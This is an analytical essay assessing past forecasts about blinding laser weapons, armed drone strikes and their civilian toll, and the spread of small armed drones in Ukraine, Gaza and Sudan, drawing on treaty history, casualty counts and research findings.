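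The American weapon was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which was mounted on an M16 rifle. The army described it as a device for finding and jamming enemy optics, but it could burn a retina from about 900 metres. According to Doswald-Beck, the two weapons helped the campaign because many ministries had thought such weapons were still far off.

In January 1995 the United States was still the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose any treaty on blinding lasers. That May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and the Pentagon began a high-level review. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, asking him to support a ban. The army nevertheless signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training versions on 31 August. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically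 designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support a treaty. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were settling the treaty's text, the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS.

### What Protocol IV forbids

States adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on 13 October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Armed forces that use other lasers must take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people permanently.

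Sweden and the ICRC had wanted a broader rule against deliberate blinding. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face war crimes charges, so the negotiators made states responsible for taking precautions. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four others objected that a ban would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate. The protocol allows both production and stockpiling.

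The protocol protects the naked eye and the eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It does not cover blinding as a side effect of lawful laser use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". A laser aimed at a camera damages a sensor, but binoculars intensify the beam before it reaches the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call that injury incidental. But the ban concerns unenhanced vision, so it is hard to apply to a weapon designed only to blind people who are looking through binoculars.

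The definition of blindness is narrow as well. The victim must see worse than 20/200 "using both eyes", so at 20 feet he cannot see what a person with normal sight can see at 200. A soldier who loses one eye is not blind by this standard. An eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna advised against any numerical threshold, because it measures how blurred vision is, while a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could establish violations.

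*Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), a law review article by a Human Rights Watch consultant, describes how quickly a reviewer tested these limits. On 1 November 1995 the reviewer, an army lawyer, wrote that the states had meant to forbid only the mass blinding of soldiers. That reading would have left armies free to blind soldiers one at a time, and Perry rejected it in May 1996.

### Eye injuries in the field

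Reports of lasers blinding people in war go back to the 1970s, but few are well documented. The largest figure is for the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. FAS's *Anti-Personnel Lasers* gives more than 4,000 "documented" Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers and infers that Iraq used some of the lasers to injure people deliberately. *Laser blinding weapons*, a page on a laser safety website, traces the claim to a CIA document of June 1997. American military medical intelligence was more cautious, judging that tank rangefinders or other lasers had probably caused eye injuries and that Iraqi crews had possibly used them to blind. Even if the figure is right, it is about 1% of Iran's killed and wounded, which most estimates put at several hundred thousand.

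The evidence from Afghanistan is thinner. Laser Wars reports that doctors claimed to have treated "scores" of villagers for blindness after Soviet offensives, and that a former Soviet soldier described blinding people with a laser on his vehicle. A military historian concluded that Soviet troops had probably used ordinary rangefinders, and had blinded "at least one" fighter.

The records of the US forces are much better, and nearly all the injuries in them are accidents. *Laser Eye Injuries in Military Occupations* (Harris, Lincoln and colleagues, 2003) describes ten cases from 1984 to 2000, chosen to show the range of ways such injuries happen. Nine were unintentional. In one of these, a soldier thought his rangefinder was broken, held it at arm's length, looked into the wrong end and pressed the switch. In the tenth case, a soldier in the 1991 Gulf War was looking through a monocular at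 a position 3,000 metres away when he saw an orange-red flash. He lost the central vision in his left eye, and the army discharged him.

In at least eight of the ten cases, the patient kept or recovered good sight in at least one eye, so those injuries would not count as blindness under the protocol. A dedicated laser weapon might well do more harm, because a rangefinder's beam is often narrow enough to hit only one eye, while the ICRC expected a laser weapon's beam to be at least half a metre wide at one kilometre.

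Harris and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 220 confirmed laser eye injuries, military and civilian, between 1964 and 1996. They warn that the true number is unknown, because many people never report an injury, some never notice the invisible beam that caused it, and others blame lasers for irritation caused by dust or sun.

### Dazzlers in Iraq

American troops in Iraq began using green lasers called dazzlers in about 2007. A dazzler is meant to get a driver's attention at a checkpoint, or to blind him for a few minutes if he keeps coming, so that soldiers don't have to shoot. The Army's green lasers emit several hundred milliwatts, compared with less than five for a classroom pointer.

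Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US forces, reported in 2009 that one American command in Iraq had recorded 64 laser incidents since November 2008. They had injured 45 soldiers, two of them permanently. One had aimed his laser dazzler at an approaching vehicle through a bulletproof window, which reflected the beam into his eye. The other was standing guard in a tower when an American convoy hit him with a laser.

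The number of incidents seems to have risen quickly. Physics Today's *GIs blinded, hospitalized by laser 'friendly fire'* (2009), published at the end of March, reported 12 incidents involving 14 soldiers in a single unit since November, including one soldier blinded in one eye. The two counts may not cover the same troops. The command had also tightened its reporting rules, so part of the increase may come from better record-keeping.

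The ICRC had told sceptics that deliberate dazzling is "virtually impossible" in war because the energy needed to dazzle is so close to the energy that blinds, and that in daytime the necessary light would inevitably blind. In Iraq about 4% of the recorded injuries were permanent. The share of all exposures that caused lasting damage was probably lower, because soldiers who saw a flash and recovered at once are less likely to appear in the records. The ICRC therefore overstated the danger of this type of laser, but it was right that a laser which dazzles at one distance can injure at a shorter one. The Marines started to fit their dazzlers with a control that cuts the power if anyone comes within 65 metres, and a model they ordered in 2018 adjusts its output when it detects a person or object near the beam.

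The count covers only American soldiers, so it doesn't show that dazzlers mostly hurt the side that used them. Soldiers presumably pointed them at Iraqi drivers far more often than at each other. The US military said it knew of no injured Iraqis, but an Iraqi with a small blind spot had little reason to report it to the army that caused it. Neither Baghdad hospitals nor human rights campaigners had a reliable estimate. No one has worked out how many drivers are alive because a soldier used a laser instead of a rifle. Human Rights Watch's military analyst accepted that casualties at checkpoints had fallen but doubted that dazzlers were the only reason.

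### Aircrew and anti-drone lasers

Lasers now hit aircrew more often than anyone else. Pilots reported more than 12,000 laser strikes to the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2024, presumably nearly all by people on the ground with cheap handheld devices. Since 2010 pilots have reported a few hundred injuries, most minor. Military cases are rarer. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers shone from near a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen, and in November 2025 Britain accused a Russian ship, the *Yantar*, of pointing lasers at the pilots of a patrol aircraft. The 1988 Navy panel was right that lasers would become a common hazard to aircrew, but investigators have not blamed a laser for the loss of an airliner.

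Ukraine reported that three border guards suffered severe eye injuries in July 2016 while they watched the front line near Donetsk through binoculars and monoculars. If someone aimed a laser at them, it is unclear whether the protocol bans such an attack, because of its wording on optical equipment.

Much stronger lasers have since entered service to shoot down drones. According to Laser Wars, Israel became the first country known to have formally deployed a fully proven laser for air defence in late December 2025, while the US Army had kept laser weapons overseas for years without confirming whether they had destroyed anything in combat. These weapons are lawful because they are designed to burn aircraft, but their beams can also permanently blind anyone who looks into them or, at short range, into their reflections. The duty to take precautions applies to every launch site. There is no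 public count of eye injuries from these systems.

### Why the mass blindings did not come

The timing of the American decision is the best evidence that the ban worked. The Pentagon dropped the LCMS five weeks after ordering it, even though the army could have argued that the protocol allowed it as a weapon against optics. A spokesman said that the aim was to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. The officials who cancelled the weapon acted because of the warning, which is evidence that the forecast helped prevent the harm it predicted. Norinco also appears to have taken the ZM-87 off the market.

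But there was little for the ban to stop. According to Peters, the United States had by some estimates spent more than $400 million on such lasers over two decades and had not fully fielded a single one. It sent two types to the Gulf in 1991, when no treaty banned them, and used neither. The shooter needs a clear line of sight and cannot tell whether he has hit. To blind a sniper through his scope, he has to line the beam up almost exactly with it. Guided weapons could already destroy most of the targets that a laser would only have disabled. Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of war. Part of this evidence comes from Human Rights Watch, which had an interest in calling the weapon useless. The army did plan to buy about 2,500 of the LCMS, but it is a matter of record that the United States fully fielded no such laser in those two decades.

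Parts of the forecast were also exaggerated. Each LCMS would have cost $85,000 to $100,000, about 150 times the roughly $600 the government paid for an M16 rifle, though mass production might have cut that. By 2010 a company in Hong Kong was selling a one-watt handheld laser, strong enough to blind, for about $200. Cheap lasers had arrived as a consumer product, but terrorists and criminals did not use them to blind people on any scale, as had been predicted they would. Everyone who made these predictions had a reason to stress the worst case. The ICRC was trying to move indifferent governments, and armed forces that warned of Soviet lasers were asking for money to counter them.

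The best way to tell the explanations apart is to look at states that never joined the protocol and so are not bound by it. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that nobody, including these states, had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict, and suggested that stigma might be part of the reason. The claim about production is too strong, since Norinco had built and advertised one. *State of the Art and Evolution of High Energy Laser Weapons*, a US defence intelligence paper, refers to the open marketing of blinding lasers despite the ban. North Korea, which is outside the protocol, may have bought some. In 2003 American officials said that it had pointed lasers, possibly ZM-87s, at two US helicopters near the South Korean border, without injuring the crews.

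Syria is harder for the stigma theory to explain. It is also outside the protocol, and its government killed people with sarin in 2017, four years after joining the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Stigma is therefore unlikely to have kept it from using blinding lasers, and the weapon's low usefulness is a better explanation. The ban probably did end the two programmes closest to production, but the weapon's limits more likely explain why no state outside the protocol replaced them with programmes of its own.

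Better evidence could change that judgement. The Pentagon's internal papers from the summer of 1995 would show whether officers had already lost interest in the LCMS before the campaign reached them. Retinal examinations of wounded soldiers in Ukraine and Syria would show how many laser injuries go unnoticed. Anti-drone lasers will provide another test, because armies that buy them for air defence will also have a blinding weapon at no extra cost. If states outside the protocol own such lasers but don't aim them at infantry, blinding is probably of little use to them. If they do, and the protocol's members don't, the ban explains more of the members' restraint.

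## Were the promises and warnings about armed drones borne out?

The United States first fired missiles from Predator drones in late 2001 and later added the larger Reaper. Crews fly them by satellite link, often from bases in Nevada, and can watch a target for hours before they shoot. Most of the public argument has been about strikes outside declared war zones, especially in Pakistan from 2004 and in Yemen. These aircraft cost millions of dollars each, unlike the cheap drones now common over Ukraine. They are not autonomous weapons, because a person decides on every shot.

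### What officials promised and critics feared

On 29 June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that US counterterrorism operations had not caused "a single collateral death" for nearly a year, and he credited the precision of the equipment. In February 2013 Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that civilian deaths from drones were typically "in the single digits" each year. On 23 May 2013 Obama called conventional airpower and missiles "far less precise than drones" and likely to cause more civilian casualties (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2013). He also promised that no strike would go ahead without near certainty that it would not hurt civilians.

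Strictly speaking, Brennan and Feinstein were describing past strikes, not forecasting harm. But their statements also served to reassure people about future strikes, and Obama's comparison was a forecast of what bombers would do in the same places.

Critics made three predictions. In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, warned that crews who killed by remote control might develop a "PlayStation" mentality. Others expected presidents to use force too readily, because drones put no pilots at risk and, as E-International Relations argues, voters hardly notice them. In 2009 two former army officers, David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum, argued that civilian deaths would bring militants new recruits. Clark and Landay (2013) report that in a May 2013 speech Obama acknowledged the risks of "creating new enemies" and of a president coming to rely on drones too much.

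### The year without a civilian death

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation that tracks drone strikes, examined the period Brennan had described. Its report, reposted by DefenceTalk, covered 116 strikes in Pakistan that killed at least 740 people. According to Woods (2013), who worked on the investigation, the Bureau identified 45 civilians among the dead and later raised the number to 76.

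The worst of these strikes hit the town of Datta Khel on 17 March 2011 and killed an estimated 42 people. Most were tribal elders and local policemen who had met to settle a mining dispute. Pakistan protested to the American ambassador, who passed the complaint on to Washington three months before Brennan spoke. Brennan later said he had meant that the government had "no information" about any civilian death.

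Woods suggests that officials may have counted every man killed at Datta Khel as a fighter. The claim would still be wrong, because the 76 included eight children and two women. Feinstein's single-digit figure also conflicts with the Bureau's count, which Lawfare gives as 84 to 193 civilian deaths in Pakistan in 2010. Even the lowest estimate for that country alone was more than nine times the largest single-digit number.

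### Who counts as a civilian

The independent counts also differ from each other, mainly because they classify the dead differently. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) compares the totals for Pakistan from 2004 to 2013. One of its sources, the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, sorts the dead into civilians, militants and people of unknown status. Larry Lewis is an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military.

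| Pakistan, 2004–13 | Strikes | Civilians killed (minimum) | Strikes that killed civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 383 | 416 | 20% |
| New America, confirmed civilians | 370 | 258 | 9% |
| New America, civilians and unknowns | 370 | 456 | 20% |
| Pakistani government | not given | 400 | not given |

Counting the 198 unknowns as civilians raises New America's civilian total by 77% and more than doubles the share of strikes that killed a civilian. Lewis and Vavrichek prefer the higher number because the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. That number is also closer to the other two counts. The Pakistani government listed a further 200 probable civilians and thought its own figures were too low.

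The New York Times reported in 2012 that the American government counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. The White House denied this in a 2013 fact sheet, quoted by Common Dreams (2013). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, repeated the denial in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). It estimated that 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 killed 64 to 116 non-combatants, and said this count included people whom analysts had too little evidence to call combatants. Outside estimates of non-combatant deaths from the same strikes ranged from just over 200 to about 900.

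ODNI and the Bureau roughly agree on how many people died per strike. ODNI's figures work out to between 5.2 and 5.7 deaths per strike. Galey (2014) gives the Bureau's minimum as 2,183 deaths in 397 strikes from January 2009 to April 2014, or 5.5 per strike. But the Bureau classed 13% of the dead as civilians, while ODNI classed between 2% and 5% as civilians. The dispute is therefore about who the dead were, which is hard to establish from aerial video.

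ODNI argues that its analysts have intercepts, video and informants that outsiders lack, and that militants plant false reports in the local press. This is partly persuasive, since newspapers can easily count a fighter in ordinary clothes as a villager. But the government's own record in Afghanistan gives reason for doubt. After a manned air strike at Deh Bala in July 2008, an American spokesman denied that any civilians had been harmed. Villagers then identified the bodies of a wedding party, and an American inquiry confirmed dozens of casualties. In Pakistan, few investigators could reach the strike sites. Zenko's *Refining the Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative* describes leaked classified documents showing that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which ran the strikes there, did not always know whom it was killing.

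The independent counts also have weaknesses. They are based on news reports from an area few journalists could enter, and those reports often rely on unnamed officials. Good Authority's *Ethical and methodological issues in assessing drones' civilian impacts in Pakistan* points out that databases sometimes disagree even about where a strike took place.

ODNI published no separate figure for Yemen. In December 2013, seven months after Obama promised near certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured, a drone hit a wedding convoy there. Airwars reports up to 17 dead, 6 to 15 of them civilians. The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People* describes a Human Rights Watch study of six strikes in Yemen, which counted 82 dead, at least 57 of them civilians. The investigators chose the cases, so the proportion is weak evidence about other strikes. Forty-one of the 57 civilians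 died when a cruise missile carrying bomblets hit al-Majalah in 2009. That case supports Obama's claim that other missiles would do more harm than drones.

### Ten times as likely

Pakistan did not allow manned American air strikes, so nobody can compare drones with manned aircraft there. The United States used both in Afghanistan, and in 2013 Lewis used classified military data to compare their strikes there from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The study is still secret, but Geographical Imaginations, a blog by the geographer Derek Gregory, quotes its unclassified summary. A drone engagement was about ten times as likely as a manned one to cause civilian casualties, but the number of casualties per incident was about the same.

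Lewis explained the two terms to Gregory, who quotes him in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. An engagement is any use of force against a target. An incident is an engagement that causes civilian casualties. Invented numbers show how both findings can be true:

| | Manned aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 1,000 | 100 |
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian casualties | 40 | 40 |
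| Casualties per incident | 4 | 4 |
| Incidents per 100 engagements | 1 | 10 |

Comparing only the strikes that harmed someone makes drones and crewed aircraft look equally dangerous, because it leaves out the strikes that harmed nobody. Estimating the risk from the next strike requires the rate of harm per engagement. The tenfold figure does not mean that drones caused most of the harm, because they fired only 5% to 6% of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan that year. If engagements divided in the same way, drones would have caused between 34% and 39% of the incidents.

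Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, blamed the difference largely on training. Drones have precise weapons and good cameras, and analysts can study a scene before anyone fires. But according to the group's press release in Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*, drone crews and analysts had less training in avoiding civilian harm than crews of manned aircraft did. They also saw the ground through a narrow field of view, and poor communications hampered operators working far from their analysts. Commanders wanted more missions, and training takes crews away from them.

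Other work by Lewis explains why training matters. He found that most civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan began when troops mistook civilians for the enemy. They took farmers digging drainage ditches for men burying bombs, and farm tools for weapons. A precise missile hits whomever the crew has chosen, so precision doesn't correct these mistakes.

The Pakistani figures also suggest that civilian deaths depend less on the aircraft than on how people use them. Before 2008, about two-thirds of strikes there killed civilians. From 2010 the share was 13% or 14%, depending on the database, although the CIA was still flying Predators and Reapers. Smaller missiles, better intelligence or stricter rules may explain some of the fall.

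The tenfold figure may partly reflect the different jobs given to drones and jets, since an attack on one man near his home puts more bystanders at risk than an attack on fighters in open country. Outsiders cannot check whether Lewis allowed for this. He told Gregory that he would not necessarily expect the same ratio elsewhere.

Zenko's *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes in Pakistan* made a second comparison using only official data. It found 0.19 civilian deaths per strike in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, about 20 times the rate of 0.01 in the campaign against Islamic State, where manned aircraft carried out most strikes. Zenko rightly did not believe the lower figure. By 2021 the American-led coalition had acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths in some 35,000 strikes, which cuts the ratio to about five. Outside minimum counts for both campaigns give a ratio of about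 three. The targets also differed, since many strikes in Iraq and Syria hit oil trucks and empty buildings. Neither comparison supports the idea that using drones in itself makes strikes safer for civilians.

### Killing through a screen

Nobody seems to have measured whether drone crews kill more readily than other soldiers, but researchers have studied how killing affects them. In 2013 two military health researchers, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Each year about 25 in every 1,000 drone pilots had a new mental health diagnosis or began counselling, compared with 16 in 1,000 of the others. After they adjusted for age, service and earlier problems, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times that of the other pilots, a difference that chance could explain.

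Medical records probably miss many cases, because a pilot who asks for help may lose permission to fly. In 2014 a team led by Wayne Chappelle, an Air Force psychologist, reported a survey of 1,084 drone operators. Of these, 4.3% described symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, while fewer than 1% of operators had the diagnosis in their records. Among troops returning from deployment, the rate was 10% to 18%.

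Drone crews who thought of killing as a game would be unlikely to report symptoms of stress, so the studies that found these symptoms are evidence against the warning. They do not refute it, because some of the stress comes from long shifts, and crews who took too little care before a strike can still suffer after it.

Gregory argues that live video makes drone crews feel close to the troops they are protecting, and so inclined to see any Afghan nearby as a threat. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Uruzgan province followed three vehicles full of civilians and mistook the passengers for Taliban. Helicopters then attacked and killed between 15 and 21 people. If Gregory is right, critics were right to worry about how crews would judge people through a screen, but wrong to expect the crews to feel detached.

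### Did drones make force easier to use?

The number of strikes in Pakistan rose from five in 2007 to 122 in 2010, according to Johnston and Sarbahi's *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*. Obama argued that the alternatives were commando raids, bombing or invasion, all of them bloodier. His argument is plausible for a target as important as Osama bin Laden, whom commandos killed in 2011, but the United States is much less likely to have launched 122 raids or bombing missions into Pakistan in a single year. Most of these attacks probably happened because drones were available.

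Factors other than availability also affected how often drones were used. The number fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, though drones were just as easy to send. In 2017, after President Trump loosened the rules, the military reported more than 120 strikes in Yemen. Unmanned aircraft can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

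But the Bureau's figures show that civilian deaths per strike in Pakistan fell from more than three under President Bush to fewer than one under Obama. Officials could point to that improvement, while critics could point to the much larger number of strikes. Both have been harder to track since March 2019, when Trump revoked the order that required the government to publish an annual count of civilian deaths.

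### Did the strikes create more militants?

Researchers disagree most about whether strikes provoke revenge attacks. Johnston and Sarbahi studied Pakistan's seven tribal agencies, the districts where nearly all the strikes took place, week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. They argued that the week of a strike is close to random, because clouds, a shortage of drones or an official's schedule can delay it. An agency averaged 0.88 militant attacks a week overall and 0.68 in weeks with a strike, which is 23% fewer. Attacks also killed and injured fewer people in those weeks. They found no sign that militants had moved their attacks to neighbouring areas, but no evidence that the effect lasted beyond the week.

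Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, objected that the timing of strikes might not be random. If the CIA strikes when it expects an attack, strikes and attacks will coincide even if neither causes the other. If it strikes while militants are moving camp, the next week may be quiet because of the move. Mahmood and Jetter therefore used wind to isolate the effect of the strikes. Strong gusts make drones harder to fly, and there were fewer strikes on windy days. Wind should have little other effect on how many bombs militants set off a week later, so if fewer attacks follow windy days, the lack of strikes is the likely reason.

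Mahmood and Jetter applied this method to 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016 and found that strikes increased terrorism. An ordinary analysis of the same data found no effect. They attributed 16% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan and 2,964 deaths to the strikes. In the published version, *Gone with the wind* (2023), they put the share of attacks at up to 19%. A replication, *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced all the results.

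The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction. The 2019 paper estimates that one strike caused more than four extra attacks a day over the following week. For 420 strikes, that comes to at least 11,760 attacks. If those were 16% of the total, Pakistan would have had 73,500 attacks in eleven years, or 18 a day, far more than it suffered. The method also measures only the effect of strikes that wind could prevent, and those strikes may differ from the rest.

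Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied the drone programme as a whole rather than single strikes. They linked it to 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, which had previously seen about 21. The strikes did too little damage to explain this drop. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to militants who feared being targeted, and so stopped travelling and using phones and began to distrust one another.

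These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Constant surveillance could suppress militants in the tribal areas while each strike provoked attacks in Pakistani cities. Johnston and Sarbahi's data, which cover the tribal agencies and surrounding districts, would mostly miss those city attacks. Johnston and Sarbahi also counted attacks in the same week as a strike, whereas Mahmood and Jetter counted attacks in the following days and weeks. Nobody has yet tested this explanation with a single dataset.

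None of the three studies measured recruitment directly. Mahmood and Jetter came closest, finding more anti-American protests and more Google searches for "jihad" after strikes, but most people who search for a word or join a protest never join a militant group. Shah's *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018) relied on interviews and found little effect on recruitment. In 2015 he interviewed 147 adults from North Waziristan, the most heavily bombed agency, and he reports in Dawn's *Why drone blowback in Pakistan is a myth* that 79% of them supported the strikes. Tahir and Ahmad dispute his assumptions and findings. His interviewees included many lawyers, businessmen and party officials, who had more to fear from the militants than most people did and were unlikely recruits. They were also unlikely to include anyone who had already joined a militant group because of a strike.

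The wider evidence is limited. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, point out that earlier research dealt almost entirely with short-term effects in Pakistan, although many other countries now own armed drones. Some people have sought revenge for drone strikes. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to blow up a car in New York's Times Square in 2010, said he was responding to strikes in Pakistan. Johnston and Sarbahi consider it almost impossible to get reliable data on how many others joined militant groups for the same reason.

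## Was the spread of small armed drones foreseen?

In 2024 Ukrainian factories and workshops built about two million drones. Many were small quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars, carried a grenade or a rocket warhead, and attacked individual soldiers and vehicles. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, some officials and researchers had forecast that armed drones would become this cheap and this common, but they were much worse at predicting who would fly the drones and what the pilots would do.

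### Hobby drones and killer robots

Official warnings were mostly about terrorism. In January 2016 the Remote Control project, a British research group, warned that extremists could fit explosives to shop-bought drones and attack targets in Britain. In September 2017 Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI, told a Senate committee that he expected terrorists to bring drone attacks to the United States "imminently". He was extrapolating from Iraq, where Islamic State fighters had been dropping grenades from quadcopters in the battle for Mosul. The head of US special operations said some 70 of their drones had once nearly halted the Iraqi advance for a day.

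T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the US National Defense University, expected armies to use such weapons too. In a 2016 paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, he argued that small, smart and cheap weapons would give minor states and armed groups abilities that only great powers had previously had.

AI researchers were worried about a different weapon, one that selects its own targets. On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, released an open letter on autonomous weapons, which 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and about 17,000 other people eventually signed. One example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. The letter excluded drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions. The signatories thought autonomous weapons were feasible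 "within years, not decades". Because the weapons require no rare materials, the signatories expected every major army to mass-produce them and called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They then expected the weapons to be sold on the black market and used by terrorists, dictators and warlords to assassinate people or kill members of one ethnic group. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against these weapons, went further in his Scientific American article *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

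In November 2017 the institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners showed to diplomats in Geneva. In the film, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires three grams of explosive into the skull. He says that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city and that the drones are unstoppable. Unknown attackers then use them to kill politicians and students, picking out the students through social media.

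| Forecast | Cost | Users | Victims | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials, 2016–17 | Price of a hobby drone | Terrorists | Crowds and public figures in Western countries | A pilot nearby |
| Hammes, 2016 | Low | Small states and armed groups, as well as great powers | Mainly armed forces | Less and less |
| Open letter, 2015 | Low enough for mass production | Major armies, then terrorists, dictators and warlords | Political opponents, ethnic groups | None in choosing targets |
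| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | $25 million for half a city | Armies, then unknown attackers | People chosen by face or opinion | None after launch |

Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, immediately objected to the film. He argued that governments had little reason to mass-produce a weapon for massacring civilians, that terrorists could not mass-produce one, and that simple defences such as chicken wire would stop very small charges. Russell and three colleagues answered that a weapon without a pilot can kill on whatever scale its owner can afford.

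### The toll in Ukraine

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine checks reports of civilian casualties and counts those caused by short-range drones, which soldiers fly near the front, separately from those caused by the long-range drones that hit cities. By the end of April 2025, the mission had counted at least 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries from short-range drones since the full-scale invasion, according to Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89% of these casualties, and the rest occurred in Russian-occupied territory.

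The numbers then rose steeply. The table combines the mission's bulletins for February, March and May, all published by UN Ukraine, with UN figures from two news articles. The February bulletin is *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — February 2026* (2026), and the articles are Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*, used for July, and EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). The October figures are from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026).

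| 2026 | Killed by short-range drones | Injured | Total | Share of all civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 52 | 222 | 274 | 29% |
| March | 66 | 369 | 435 | 31% |
| May | 64 | 539 | 603 | 30% |
| July | 111 | 710 | 821 | 27% |
| September | not given | not given | 562 | 23% |
| October | 68 | 380 | 448 | 19% |

There were 3,143 casualties in these six months, more than the 3,030 in the war's first 38 months. July was the worst month on record for this weapon. By October the toll had fallen by 45%, and the mission links part of the fall in Kherson region, in the south, to a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky. During the ceasefire, the mission recorded no civilian casualties there from attacks, only from mines.

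The true toll is higher, because the mission can verify very little in occupied territory. Russian officials said attacks of all kinds killed at least 90 people there in October, but the mission could confirm 12.

Small drones added to an older kind of bombardment without replacing it, so forecasters who concentrated on small drones would still have missed most of the harm. In Ukraine in October 2026, long-range missiles and drones caused 55% of civilian casualties, and glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, caused another 18%. Danielle Bell, head of the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, said that more civilians died in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025 (*In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks*, 2026).

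### What the pilots could see

Kherson city lies across the Dnipro river from Russian positions. In May 2025 a separate UN body, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, reported that since July 2024 Russian units had been hunting civilians with drones along more than 100 kilometres of the Ukrainian-held bank, killing nearly 150 people. It concluded that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025 it extended the finding to a stretch of more than 300 kilometres across three regions.

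The commission relied on interviews with residents and on hundreds of videos, many of them posted on Russian Telegram channels. Pilots followed people who were walking, cycling or driving, and dropped explosives on them. They also attacked ambulances, and sometimes struck the same place again when help arrived. Russia denies targeting civilians. A blurred picture can explain an occasional mistake, but it doesn't easily explain why pilots repeatedly attacked marked ambulances, or why units published the footage with threats to anyone who stayed.

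The Kherson attacks weaken one of the main arguments against autonomous weapons, that human control helps protect civilians. Human Rights Watch argued in a 2015 memorandum to treaty delegates that machines would lack compassion, which it called a powerful check on the killing of civilians. The drone pilots in Kherson could see the civilians they were targeting on a live feed and attacked them anyway. Autonomous drones might still be worse, because a commander with enough of them would not need pilots, who can refuse orders.

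### Gaza, Sudan and elsewhere

Israeli soldiers told *+972 Magazine* in 2025 that units in Gaza had fitted Chinese commercial drones with grenades and dropped them on people, including unarmed ones, to enforce evacuation orders. The units flew these drones by hand. The Israeli army has also used AI, but mainly to suggest targets for officers to approve. Jan Egeland, head of the aid organisation the Norwegian Refugee Council, wrote in a foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) that such systems can propose targets faster than people can check them. The open letter's signatories had worried about AI inside weapons and said little about its use in headquarters.

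Drone strikes killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026, according to UN human rights office figures in *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan* (Bernacchi, 2026). That is about 163 a month, more than even July's 111 deaths from short-range drones in Ukraine. But the two counts cover different weapons, because both sides in Sudan also fly large imported drones. The ICRC's *Sudan* (2026) attributes most of the recent air attacks there to armed drones.

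One side in that war resembles the warlords in the open letter. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that the US government accused in January 2025 of committing genocide, have repeatedly struck towns with drones. But human operators launch the drones, and the group appears to have obtained its larger ones from foreign governments rather than the black market.

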